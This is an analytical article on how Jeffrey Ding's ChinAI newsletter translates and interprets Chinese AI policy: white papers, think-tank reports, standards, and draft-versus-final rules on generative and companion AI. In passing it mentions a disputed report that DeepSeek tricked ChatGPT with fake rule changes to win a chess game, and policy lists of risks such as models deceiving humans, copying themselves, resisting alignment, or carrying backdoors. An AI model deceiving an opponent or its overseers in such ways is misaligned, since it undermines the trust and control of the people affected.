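# How the ChinAI Newsletter reads Chinese government AI policy and think-tank reports

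## The newsletter and the documents it translates

ChinAI is an English-language newsletter in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing on artificial intelligence and comments on it. Ding, an assistant professor at George Washington University, started it in 2018. The material includes technology journalism, company profiles and essays by philosophers. It also includes government plans, regulations, technical standards, reports by policy institutes, and white papers, which are non-binding documents that survey a field and recommend action. These official and semi-official texts are a minority. Of the twelve issues listed in the *ChinAI Newsletter* archive from 9 March to early June 2026, only #351, on a state think tank's AI safety tests, has such a text as its headline subject.

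Ding moved from Shanghai to Iowa City at the age of three and kept up his Chinese at weekend school, then as a language major at the University of Iowa. In McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, he traced the newsletter to his time as a master's student at Oxford, where a new centre for AI governance was looking for interns, preferably ones who knew Chinese. Ding joined and began a report on China's AI development. His research led him to texts that few Western analysts had digested, including a 500-page book on China's AI strategy by the technology company Tencent and a government think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). CAICT belongs to MIIT, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Ding translated chapters and emailed them to colleagues, and the weekly email grew into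 the newsletter. After about a year it had more than 4,000 subscribers, according to a biography on file with the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China.

Ding translates because information about AI flows mostly one way, from English into Chinese. In a review of the newsletter's early work, which the news site TechNode republished, he wrote that Chinese outlets translate and analyse big Western AI stories within a day or two. He attributed this speed to fierce competition among Chinese technology media. Few English readers can follow Chinese writing on AI as closely, even though much of it is freely available online. According to the newsletter's own description, the people who know most about many questions in Chinese AI are Chinese people writing in Chinese.

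There is good evidence for the first half of this claim. Ding noted in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that a CAICT report he discussed in January 2026 cites a German research centre's working paper on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), an international list of language-model vulnerabilities and Stanford's AI Index. For the second half, the dates in *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), give a rough measure. CSET, one of the main translators of Chinese technology policy, took five weeks to publish an English version of a February 2024 technical document on generative AI. It took fifteen months for the guidelines on AI standards that China published in July 2024.

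### How an issue is made

Many feature translations start with a vote. In an "Around the Horn" issue, Ding previews ten Chinese articles he found interesting, nearly all from the past week or so. Each preview links to the original, summarizes it briefly and names the publisher. Readers vote by email or in the comments, and the winner becomes the next week's feature. Ding explains in *Around the Horn (26th episode)* that votes from paying subscribers count for more, although everyone receives the same content. The early issues had no vote. Ding gave all of issue #14, *The Bostrom of China?*, to a philosopher's essay on superintelligence because he thought it important.

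Policy documents therefore compete with other kinds of writing for readers' votes. The ten candidates in Ding's *Around the Horn (21st episode)*, from 2025, included two CAICT reports, on data labelling and building datasets, as well as a profile of a chip entrepreneur and a long feature on an ice factory during a heatwave. Readers sometimes choose the official text. They voted overwhelmingly for the CAICT report that became issue #343, although Ding had been hoping for an article called "The People who Resist AI". But a regulation or white paper that loses the vote may never get more than a two-sentence preview, so the archive is not a reliable register of Chinese AI policy.

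Issue #343 has the usual parts: a "Context" note on where the text comes from, Ding's commentary under "Key Takeaways", a link to the translation, and recommended reading at the end. The translation covered only the first half of the document, which was a slide version of the full report's main points. Ding promised notes on the second half for the following week and asked for volunteers to translate the full report. He limited one remark about what the report left out to the part he had read so far, as anyone citing a partial translation has to do.

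Ding also gives his own views in the commentary. *China's Overhyped Embodied AI Sector* (Ding, 2026) opens with his thesis that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that AI spreads slowly through its economy. He then presents a Chinese magazine's critical article on robotics start-ups as an answer to people who doubt the thesis. This is a fair use of a translation, but it means that Ding is arguing as well as summarizing in the Key Takeaways. Readers can check them against the linked translation, which is usually a shared Google document.

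Issue #377, dated 12 October 2026, is the newest in a mid-October podcast listing of Ding's *ChinAI Newsletter*, and others have probably followed. It features an essay on American dominance in data centres that won the vote in #376 a week earlier. The essay dates from 2024, so the rule about recent articles is not strict.

### Who issued the document, and what force it has

The source line in each preview shows who produced the text, which is the first thing to establish when reading any official document. One candidate in the 21st episode, for example, concerned the "AI+" action plan of the State Council, China's cabinet, but the text was a technology news portal's breakdown of the plan. The breakdown has no official standing, although the plan it describes directs the work of the whole government.

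The table sets out the main kinds of document, from the most authoritative to the least.

| Document | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| National plan | State Council | Directs ministries and local governments; sets no penalties for companies |
| Ministry measures | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), MIIT and other ministries | Bind companies; rank below a law |
| Mandatory standard | National standards authorities | Companies must comply |
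| Recommended standard | National standards authorities, with drafts from committees such as TC260 | Voluntary, unless a rule or contract refers to it |
| White paper or think-tank report | CAICT; China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) | None |
| Company institute report | Tencent Research Institute | None |

This is an order of political authority, which does not exactly match legal force. A regulator can penalise a company for breaking ministry measures, but no one can penalise it for failing to help meet a target in a national plan.

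The State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017 aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, a goal Ding discussed in the Future of Life Institute's *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding*. The plan also set interim targets for 2020 and 2025, and left most of the detail of how to reach these goals to ministries and local governments. Ding told the McKinsey Global Institute that local and provincial governments account for more than half of China's public spending on science and technology. As an example of their role, he cited Hefei, an inland city that built a cluster of speech-recognition companies around one large firm and one university.

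Companies first meet binding rules in ministry measures. The most important example for AI is the Interim Measures on generative AI, which regulators enacted in July 2023. According to Zou's *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, they deal mainly with the safety and security of information content. That emphasis fits CAC, which led the work. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), a survey of Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of the American and British AI safety institutes, describes CAC as the country's main online censorship office as well as an AI regulator. Companies need its review before they can offer generative AI to the public. MIIT, which joined in issuing the measures, is responsible for the growth of the industry that CAC polices. Documents from MIIT or its think tanks are therefore likely to focus more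 on technology and markets than CAC's, which are likely to focus on content.

The authority of standards is harder to judge. Chinese law requires companies to follow mandatory standards but only encourages them to follow recommended ones. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, also publishes technical documents, which carry less authority than either. Its February 2024 document on generative AI later became the basis for a recommended national standard. In the introduction to its translation of the final text, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, given how hard Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they replace their models. But if the officials who review a product before launch use a recommended standard as their checklist, companies have little choice but to meet it.

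TC260 focuses on security and works closely with CAC. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that CAC, after its rules on generative AI, was in no hurry to issue more binding ones and kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates of a voluntary framework. Although binding measures on human-like AI companions followed in April 2026, the argument is still a good reason not to skip the voluntary documents.

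CESI is another think tank under MIIT. Its business is standards, and it led the 2018 AI Standardization White Paper. An institute of this kind has an obvious stake in the view that AI needs more standards and that China should help write the international ones. The view has wide support in Chinese industry. Ding quoted to the McKinsey Global Institute a saying that third-tier companies make products, second-tier companies make platforms and first-tier companies make standards. Some policymakers, he added, believe that other countries shut China out of setting the rules for the internet, and they do not want to see that happen again with AI. (The China Electronics Standardization Association, or CESA, is a separate body, and the two are easy to confuse.)

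CAICT's reports have no legal force either, but the institute has influence because it advises MIIT, manages the industry's main AI alliance and has evaluated AI products since 2018. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests that companies take part in these evaluations largely because a good score helps them sell their products. CAICT therefore benefits when companies and officials see testing as necessary, which is relevant when its reports recommend more testing.

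The Tencent Research Institute, at the bottom of the table, is the policy research arm of a company subject to the rules the institute writes about. Its reports are good evidence of what a large technology firm worries about and wants from regulators, but poor evidence of what the government intends. A single document, however, often has authors from more than one kind of institution. Tencent and CAICT co-wrote the book that started the newsletter. Ding pointed out that the report in #343 has four authors with affiliations to CAICT, its industry alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security. The police ministry affiliation suggests that people close to rule-making helped write the report, though it is still research and not a rule.

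### Safety or security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) is especially hard to translate because it means both "safety" and "security". In English writing on AI, "safety" usually suggests preventing harm from the systems themselves, while "security" suggests protection against attackers or threats to the state, so a translator who picks one is already interpreting the text.

Chinese Communist Party documents have called for efforts to "ensure AI is safe/secure, reliable and controllable", in a translation by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. With "safe", this sounds like an instruction to engineers to build systems that do not malfunction or escape their operators' control. It becomes a broader demand if the word is "secure": the country must be able to depend on its AI without foreign interference, and the state must keep command of the technology. "Controllable" then refers to control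 over an industry rather than a machine. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports Sheehan's finding that the Party has historically meant mainly "secure". An English reader who saw only "safe" could easily take the sentence for a commitment to research on AI safety.

Professional translators have disagreed even over a title. TC260 gave its February 2024 document an official English name with "security" in it. CSET's translation, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, uses "safety" in most places and explains the choice in a note. Neither word fits the whole text. The document lists more than 30 risks, and CSET points out that some, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information, are familiar everywhere, while others concern how a model should answer questions about Chinese politics and history. A draft standard on training data uses the term even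 more broadly. According to CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, the draft's definition covers people's physical safety, the prevention of disinformation and the censorship of criticism of Party rule.

Ding translates *anquan* as "Safety/Security", as in the title of #343. This keeps both meanings and lets the reader judge from context which one applies. The context sometimes helps. For example, a Party resolution of July 2024 called for oversight systems to ensure the *anquan* of AI. According to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the official study materials put the subject under public safety and national security, next to cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters.

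Analysts disagree about whether Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are now converging. Sheehan argues that the term *anquan* has begun to take in international concerns, including existential risk from AI. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urges caution, citing as an example of "imagined convergence" a pledge that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other companies signed in December 2024 and released in both Chinese and English. The CAICT report in #343 gives Sheehan some support by listing "value alignment lapses", a safety concern in the Western sense, among the unknown risks of more capable models. It also treats floods of low-quality AI-generated posts as a risk to society. Both come under *anquan*, so seeing the word in a title gives readers little idea which risks the document covers.

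## What the white papers and institute reports say

Readers can tell little from the word *anquan* in a title, so they have to look at the documents' contents. Ding did this in the newsletter's first year with the AI Standardization White Paper, which the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the government's standards body, issued in January 2018.

### The 2018 white paper

CESI compiled the paper under SAC's guidance, with contributions from more than 30 organizations. *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (2018), which Ding wrote with Triolo and Sacks, both analysts of Chinese technology policy, notes that most of the drafters came from companies. These included Tencent, Huawei and the facial-recognition firm SenseTime. The Chinese arms of IBM, Intel and Panasonic also took part. Ding, Triolo and Sacks pointed out that major civil society groups of the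 kind active in the American debate were absent.

The paper argues that China should move early on AI standards. In CSET's translation, the preface calls standards the "commanding heights" of industrial competition and says China and the rest of the world are at roughly the same starting line. The paper is presented as a first link between AI technology, industry and standards, with further revisions expected.

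Ding translated excerpts from the paper, and Triolo edited the translation. The excerpts cover the sections on safety, ethics and privacy and on why standards matter. DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, published them as *Translation* on 20 June 2018, alongside the article by Ding, Triolo and Sacks.

The safety section starts with the fact that a running AI system makes decisions without further instructions, and its designers may not foresee the consequences. The drafters compare AI with nuclear technology, which governments can control because it needs heavy infrastructure. But anyone with the right skills can build AI products cheaply, and their spread is hard to track. The drafters conclude that regulators need to work on the systems' goals, which should match the interests and morals of most people. They also want clear rules on whether the developer, manufacturer,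 service provider or user is liable when something goes wrong.

The paper sets out four ethical principles: human interests, liability, transparency, and "consistency of rights and responsibilities". Under the last, companies should keep proper records and accept supervision of their algorithms, but they may protect their core parameters as trade secrets. The drafters admit that neither business nor government had fully put this into practice, partly because engineers tend to ignore ethical questions when they build products.

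The privacy section is the most pointed. Existing rules relied on consent, but an AI system can infer things that people never agreed to disclose, such as facts about someone's friends from that person's online behaviour. The section therefore calls for rules on the use of data as well as its collection. It also warns of harm from government departments and officials who misuse personal data, which is notable in a government-issued document.

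However, these excerpts give a slanted impression of the whole document. DigiChina chose them as some of the most interesting parts, and according to the contents list in CSET's translation, the sections on safety, ethics and privacy take up about three pages of more than fifty. Most of the rest describes technologies, companies and standards bodies. A reader who knew only the excerpts could take the drafters for privacy advocates, but the drafters also saw monitoring the public mood as a benefit of AI. In the preface, they look forward to AI that can "promptly grasp changes in collective consciousness and psychology" and so improve "social governance".

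Ding, Triolo and Sacks were more interested in what the government would do with standards. They argued that standards inside China act like regulation. The standards fill in the details of higher-level laws, and officials can audit companies against them even when they are not formally binding. Internationally, China wanted what officials call a "right to speak", meaning a recognized say in setting the rules. There was also a financial motive, since a company can collect royalties from others when its patented technology becomes part of a standard.

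As evidence that standards are a priority, the article notes that the Chinese word for "standards" appears 24 times in the State Council's 2017 AI plan, almost as often as the word for "policy", at 26. This is weak evidence, because the word is common in any industrial plan. Better evidence comes from the first session of SC 42, the new international committee on AI standards, held in Beijing in April 2018. CESI led a large delegation there, and a CESI official became convenor of a study group on computational methods. The committee was also likely to take up social questions such as algorithmic bias. The three authors worried that if China shaped this work, government-driven technical bodies would gain influence at the expense of independent civil society.

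### What became of the plan

The argument about domestic standards has held up well. The clearest later example is the nominally voluntary security standard for generative AI. Readers can find out what happened to the rest of the plan in later documents from the same institutions.

In 2020 SAC, CAC and several ministries issued guidelines for a national system of AI standards. The introduction to CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2020) describes them as especially detailed on language and speech technology. CESI then revised its white paper to carry out the guidelines. According to the preface in CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021), the revision would provide a framework and a list of standards based on the guidelines. The preface also acknowledges that China's AI industry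 had large gaps in basic technology and few commercially successful applications.

CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025), a slide presentation dated 8 July 2025, gives the position seven years after the original paper.

| Aim in 2018 | Position in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| A standing organization for AI standards | National AI subcommittee, which SAC approved in March 2020 |
| A system of standards for the whole field | Official guidelines in 2020 and a new version in 2024 |
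| Security standards | Three published in 2025, all on generative AI |
| Ethics standards | One, on ethics review committees, still a proposal |
| A leading role in international standards | Leads nine SC 42 standards, six of them published |

The organizational parts of the plan were clearly set up, but there is less to show for its work on safety and ethics. CESI lists 21 national standards under safety and governance, but only three have the number of a published standard and eleven are still "proposed". Those three cover generative AI services, the labelling of their data and the data used to train them. Little of this can be credited to the 2018 plan, because regulators wrote the three standards in response to a technology that the plan's drafters were not considering. Other entries on the list, such as guardrails and the security of AI agents, are also responses to newer products.

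The white paper and the 2020 guidelines both had a category called "security/ethics". The 2024 version calls it "security/governance" and has no separate heading for ethics. The government has not dropped the subject, since CESI also refers to official measures on ethics review in science and technology. But the four principles of 2018 did not lead to four sets of standards.

The international results are mixed too. By CESI's count, SC 42 has 81 standards; the EU led 31, China nine and the United States eight. China still convenes the working group on computational methods, the subject its official took on in April 2018. The group on trustworthiness, which is closer to the social questions that worried Ding, Triolo and Sacks, has a European convenor. CESI plans to take a larger part in that group's work, which suggests it does not yet see itself as a leader there. China is far more dominant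 in a group on AI for multimedia at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, where CESI credits it with 96 of 100 standards.

CESI has reason to present its field as busy and successful, and a count of standards does not measure how many companies use them. The 2024 guidelines set a target for officials to promote the standards in more than 1,000 enterprises by 2026, but those enterprises may not comply with them.

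### Tencent on large models

Tencent contributed to the 2018 white paper. Six years later, the Tencent Research Institute published its own report on the security and ethics of large models, the systems behind chatbots. Ding covered the report in two issues, a week apart, in February 2024: #253, *Tencent Research Institute releases Large Model Security & Ethics Report* (Ding, 2024), and #254, *Tencent Res. Institute Tackles Value Alignment in Large Model Security & Ethics* (Ding, 2024).

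The recommendations cover conventional computer security and value alignment, the effort to make a model's behaviour fit human values. On security, *Tencent Report* (Anderson, 2024), a short news summary, describes advice to safeguard the source code of large models and to protect the company's assets, development process and computing environments. Value alignment was the subject of #254. The 2018 drafters had similarly written that an AI system's goals should match most people's interests and morals. By 2024, the idea was known as value alignment and was part of a large company's research.

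According to ChinAI, the institute wrote the report with a school at Tsinghua University, a laboratory at Zhejiang University, and Tencent's Hunyuan and Zhuque teams. Hunyuan is Tencent's large model, and Zhuque is a security laboratory. Because the Tencent teams build and protect such a product, they know the technical problems of making one safe first-hand. They also have a stake in which solutions the government prefers, which matters when judging the report's advice.

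Tencent gives up little by following advice to protect source code, since it would want to keep its code secret anyway. Value alignment is work that developers do inside their own companies, so officials who accept that safety depends mainly on it have less reason to demand outside inspection or delay a launch. The advice may still be right, and an independent security researcher might well give the same. But a regulated company's report is most informative where the company agrees to a burden, such as disclosing more about its models or letting outsiders test them.

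Tencent did accept some burdens in December 2024, when it signed the AI Safety Commitments of China's AI industry alliance, which CAICT manages. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarizes them as promises to set up risk management teams, test models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, and be more transparent. The commitments went beyond the security of the signatories' own code, but they were still self-regulation. Neither the report nor the pledge is good evidence of what CAC would require of Tencent.

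### CAICT on new risks

The CAICT governance report that Ding covered in #343, in January 2026, has closer ties to government, since some of its authors are affiliated with MIIT and the police ministry. Ding discussed the report again a week later in #344, along with the industry's safety commitments.

Much of the report catalogues risks, with recent examples. These range from value alignment lapses to low-quality AI content. The news platform Jinri Toutiao, whose figures the report cites, reported blocking more than 930,000 low-quality AI items in 2024 and penalizing more than 7.8 million repetitive or identical posts.

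CAICT's authors worry that open-source software makes misuse easier. They cite KawaiiGPT, a chatbot for hackers that appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in September 2025 and took less than five minutes to install. Ding usefully compared this with another analysis, which found that KawaiiGPT and a similar tool do help low-level hackers but are technically underwhelming. The CAICT example shows that such tools are easy to obtain, but it gives little indication of how much damage they can do.

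The passage is also not a sign that China is about to restrict open models. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China has increasingly prioritized using AI since DeepSeek released its open-source R1 model in January 2025. Any ministry that wanted to limit open release would have to make its case despite R1's success.

### Awareness and influence

Ding's first conclusion from the report is that Chinese scholars and policymakers are "very plugged into developments in global AI governance". The report is good evidence of this for the scholars, since it cites several foreign sources. Its list of language-model vulnerabilities, for example, comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, an international group of security specialists. Ding had seen the same list in the Tencent report two years earlier, so CAICT is not alone in using foreign work.

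These sources are technical, though. They show that the authors follow foreign research on how models fail, but not that they follow foreign debates about how governments should regulate them. A citation can also take little effort, because Chinese media translate big Western AI stories so quickly that an author in Beijing can pick up such material without any special connection to foreign experts.

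One of the report's examples shows how such material can be repeated inaccurately. The report describes a February 2025 game of Chinese chess in which DeepSeek tricked ChatGPT into believing that the rules had changed, made a series of illegal moves and won. Ding thinks the game was ordinary chess, and points to a popular YouTube chess channel that covered the match. The report may have included the example without a close look at the game.

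The inference about policymakers depends mostly on the affiliations with MIIT and the police ministry. These make it likely that someone in each ministry knows the material, but they do not show how senior the authors are or whether anyone who drafts rules has read the report. Ding's statement is reasonable if "policymakers" includes the specialists who advise ministries, but it goes further than the evidence if it means the people who make the decisions.

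Influence on policy would leave other evidence. A rule might contain a requirement that closely follows a foreign text and was missing from earlier Chinese drafts. Officials might cite a particular study to explain a decision, or a regulator might start refusing products because of a risk experts had raised. The order of events also matters, since a think tank may be writing up a decision its ministry has already made.

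The safety commitments come closer to this than any citation does. DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed them seven months after companies at an AI summit in Seoul made similar promises. The Carnegie Endowment (January 2025) noted that the two texts use similar language. Both include tests for severe threats, openness about what advanced models can and cannot do, and security teams. The close match is hard to explain unless the Chinese drafters had the Seoul text in mind. However, it is evidence of influence only on what companies promise, and the China Media Project's warning about "imagined convergence" was about the same pledge.

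Expert work can also feed into official documents. According to Geopolitechs, the first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a voluntary document that CAC released in September 2024, drew on input that TC260 collected from across the AI community. The standards plan took a similar path, from CESI's white paper in 2018 to official guidelines two years later. But SAC guided the white paper from the start and then led the guidelines, so CESI's experts may have persuaded the government, or they may have worked out the details of something it already wanted.

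CAICT's report of November 2025 has a section on "frontier risks", including models that resist alignment. But the newsletter AI Safety in China, covering that year's World Internet Conference, an annual event in China, found that experts were driving the discussion of such risks and that top leaders had not yet taken it up. Ding made a similar distinction when he told Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based news site, that China's progress on the risks of powerful AI was "not necessarily just from policy actions". Some of it came from laboratories and researchers, especially at Peking and Tsinghua universities.

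## Comparing drafts with final rules on generative and companion AI

Chinese regulators publish many AI rules as drafts for comment, and Ding has used the differences between drafts and final rules to examine whether companies can resist the state. These changes are better evidence of influence than citations in a report, because they show that someone in government reconsidered the wording.

The method is to compare the draft with the final text and mark each duty that regulators weakened, dropped or added. Matching duties by subject works best because article numbers shift between versions. English translations can also mislead, since translators may render the same Chinese word differently. For example, one writes that training data should have "veracity" and another "authenticity". A duty that seems to have been dropped may still appear in another article, a technical standard or a higher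 law. The last step is to ask who wanted the change, which usually takes evidence from outside the two texts.

### The generative AI rules of 2023

CAC published its draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. The final Interim Measures are dated 10 July and took effect on 15 August. In January 2026, Ding cited them in ChinAI issue #341, *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, as an example of how much a rule can change between draft and final version.

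Ding's example is the requirement for training data. Article 7 of the draft, in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), would have required developers to "be able to ensure" that their data were true, accurate, objective and diverse. Article 7 of the final text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires them to "take effective measures" to improve these qualities in their data.

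The difference matters a great deal to developers that train on internet text. No one can guarantee that billions of web pages are true, so every large model would have broken the draft rule. The final rule requires an effort, which a company can make and document. Legal researchers Sun and Zeng compare the two texts in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* and call this a shift from duties about outcomes to duties about conduct.

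Several other provisions changed too.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| In-house use | Unclear whether the rules apply | Exempt |
| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
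| Profiling of users | Banned | No ban |
| Security assessment before launch | All public services | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilize people |
| Fines set by the measures | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |
| Service agreement with registered users | Not mentioned | Required |

Most of these changes helped companies, but some are smaller than they look. The final article drops the three-month deadline for retraining but still lists retraining as a way to correct the model, although Sun and Zeng write that providers now merely have to stop and remove illegal content. Regulators can still impose fines under the Cybersecurity Law and other laws that the measures cite. The final text omits the draft article on collecting users' real identities, but that article was based on the Cybersecurity Law, so companies could not assume that the duty had ended.

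Sun and Zeng think it likely, though not proven, that several changes came from comments by companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, by legal experts, and by research institutes tied to MIIT. They also point out that CAC issued the draft alone, but six other bodies joined it in issuing the final text, including MIIT, the science ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency. These three are responsible for technology and growth, and the final text has new provisions on encouraging innovation, sharing computing resources and opening up public data. The companies therefore had allies inside the government, and we cannot tell from the wording alone whose objections led to the changes.

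### The security standard

TC260's security standard for generative AI went through four public versions: a draft in October 2023, a technical document in February 2024, a draft national standard in May 2024 and the final national standard in April 2025. Ding covered the early changes in #271, *Key Chinese GenAI Security Standard Changelog*. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* says that companies widely follow TC260's technical documents, even though they are provisional, because regulators favour them.

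In #341, Ding cites the blacklist of data sources as a requirement that TC260 dropped. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) required developers to keep such a list and barred them from training on data from any source on it. They had to list any source in which more than 5% of the content was "illegal and unhealthy" information, a category that ranges from subversion to pornography.

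The blacklist is a poor example of regulators backing down. The February 2024 document drops the word "blacklist", as Ding says, and no longer requires companies to maintain a list, but it keeps most of the duty. In CSET's translation, developers must assess a source before collecting from it, and may not collect if more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy. They must then check what they have collected and apply the same limit before training. The 5% limit is also in the final standard.

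In October 2023, TC260 proposed barring developers from using any foundation model, a large general model on which other services run, that had not been registered with the authorities. The February 2024 version was slightly narrower, covering only services based on another company's model. It still appeared to rule out Meta's Llama 3 and other foreign open models, which many Chinese start-ups might want to adapt. The May 2024 draft, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2024), has no such rule.

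*What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) attributes the change to "substantial questioning" by the AI industry and many experts. Ding describes the blog's author as an analyst at a large Chinese technology company, who is well placed to know but also has a stake in the subject. The rule may have been less strict in practice than it looked. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that some Chinese lawyers thought a company could still get approval if it had retrained the foreign model enough.

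Other changes loosened some rules and tightened others. The October 2023 draft prohibited errors in a model's answers, while the February 2024 document called only for technical measures to reduce them, much like the change in the Interim Measures. But the February document also added a rule that providers should suspend users who entered prohibited content three times in a row or five times in a day. The May draft let providers set their own thresholds. It also left out a passage in the February document that told companies to watch for AI that might deceive humans or copy itself.

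The final standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the same two agencies, is more detailed in several places. Developers must regularly inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Companies that run models on phones and other devices must filter output on the device and issue security updates. The standard also requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of the listed risks, a figure not among the main requirements in the May draft. An annex of about 25 pages explains how to check compliance.

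The annex can matter more than the wording of a rule. Under the May 2024 draft, companies that trained on what users typed "must" have records of the users' authorization. Under the final text they "should" have them, but a company passes the annex's test only if every sampled item has a record. Comparing only the main text would therefore make the duty look weaker than it is in an assessment.

### The companion AI measures

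In #341, Ding applied the lesson of these earlier cases to CAC's companion AI measures, which were still in draft. CAC had published them on 27 December 2025, and Digital Policy Alert lists 25 January 2026 as the end of the comment period. The measures cover services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally, such as virtual girlfriends. The issue's feature translation was a critical article by Chen He, a data compliance manager at a large Chinese securities firm.

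Chen He accepted that companion AI is a high-risk area but thought the draft was too demanding and that companies would object together. The main complaint was about Article 15, which barred providers from training on users' conversations without "separate consent", meaning each user's specific agreement to this use. The existing security standard let companies use the conversations by default if users could reach the opt-out switch within four clicks. Chen He showed the opt-out screen of Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, and asked whether readers would agree if the request popped up as soon as they opened the app. Most presumably would not, and companies would lose data they use to improve their models. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* goes further, saying such data would become "almost impossible to obtain".

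Chen He expected the final version to differ significantly from the draft, as it had in 2023. Ding agreed. Many readers had noticed a requirement to use training data that reflect "core socialist values", the Party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. Ding predicted that regulators would weaken it because such close scrutiny of training data would be very hard to enforce.

Ding wrongly attributes this requirement to Article 6. In the full translation by Geopolitechs, it is the first item of Article 10. Article 6 encourages companies to offer services in areas such as culture and companionship for the elderly, and to build an "application ecosystem" consistent with the same values. The shared wording may explain the mistake. Ding correctly cites Article 15 for separate consent. In the issued text, the two duties are in Articles 11 and 16.

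CAC and four other agencies issued that text on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. The table compares the draft with the summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Issued text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Emotional interaction, not defined | Ongoing emotional interaction; customer service, work assistants and learning services excluded |
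| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information only |
| Values in training data | Consistent with core socialist values and reflecting traditional culture | Must comply with core socialist values |
| Minors | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship | No virtual partners or relatives; guardian's consent for other services if under 14 |
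| Fines set by the measures | None | Up to 200,000 yuan |

As Chen He expected, regulators kept the separate consent requirement only for sensitive personal information, so providers may train on the rest of a conversation without it. Ding's prediction was wrong, because training data must still comply with core socialist values. At most, regulators may have dropped the phrase about traditional culture, which the law firm's summary does not mention. They also added content that violates core socialist values to the list of things a companion service may not generate. The draft list had not mentioned these values.

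Ding mistakenly treated two kinds of duty as alike. The 2023 precedent concerned the truth and accuracy of training data, which no developer could guarantee. Core socialist values are a political requirement, and companies already had a way to test for them. The security standard lists eight kinds of content that violate these values, including separatism and "false and harmful information". Under its assessment method, companies check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and 96% of those items must be free of such content and the other listed risks.

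The change on consent also helped companies less than the table suggests. The security standard already called for separate consent before training on sensitive personal information, so the issued text mostly restores the existing position. The remaining duty could still burden companion services in particular. Chinese law treats health information and all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive, and people tell a virtual companion things they would not type into a search engine. A provider has to find these details in its users' conversations before it can safely train on the rest.

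The final companion AI measures are stricter than the draft in two ways. Regulators added fines, whereas in 2023 they had removed the generative AI draft's own fines. They also replaced parental permission for virtual partners with a ban for everyone under 18. The final measures may be softer on suicide risk. The draft required a human to take over the conversation if a user talked of suicide, but the law firm's summary lists only a duty to intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

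### Whether companies pushed back

Ding generalizes from these cases in #341, arguing that many self-described China watchers cannot explain how Chinese companies could resist the government, although "pushing back against the government is just part of the job" for a company's compliance manager or policy strategist. He also cites Alibaba and Tencent's refusal to hand over customers' loan data for a national credit-scoring scheme.

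There is good evidence that companies disagree with regulators in public. In an April 2024 article quoted by Bit Wise, Alibaba asked for a "more open attitude" to training data and warned against too much control over what goes into a model. It proposed more restrictions on output instead. Chen He's article is less direct evidence, because it shows what a compliance specialist at a securities firm, which does not build companion chatbots, thought companies would say.

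It is harder to show that this pressure changed the rules, because legal scholars objected to some of the same provisions as companies did. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, February 2026) describes a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and member of TC260, to define "emotional interaction" more precisely. Under his proposal, the rules would cover a conversation that met any two of three conditions: the system actively recognizes emotions, the results affect its answers, and it replies in a structured, empathetic style. Regulators addressed the same problem differently, by limiting the measures to ongoing interaction and listing exclusions. Singer and Sheehan also cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that a stranger who suddenly joined a private conversation about suicide could make matters worse.

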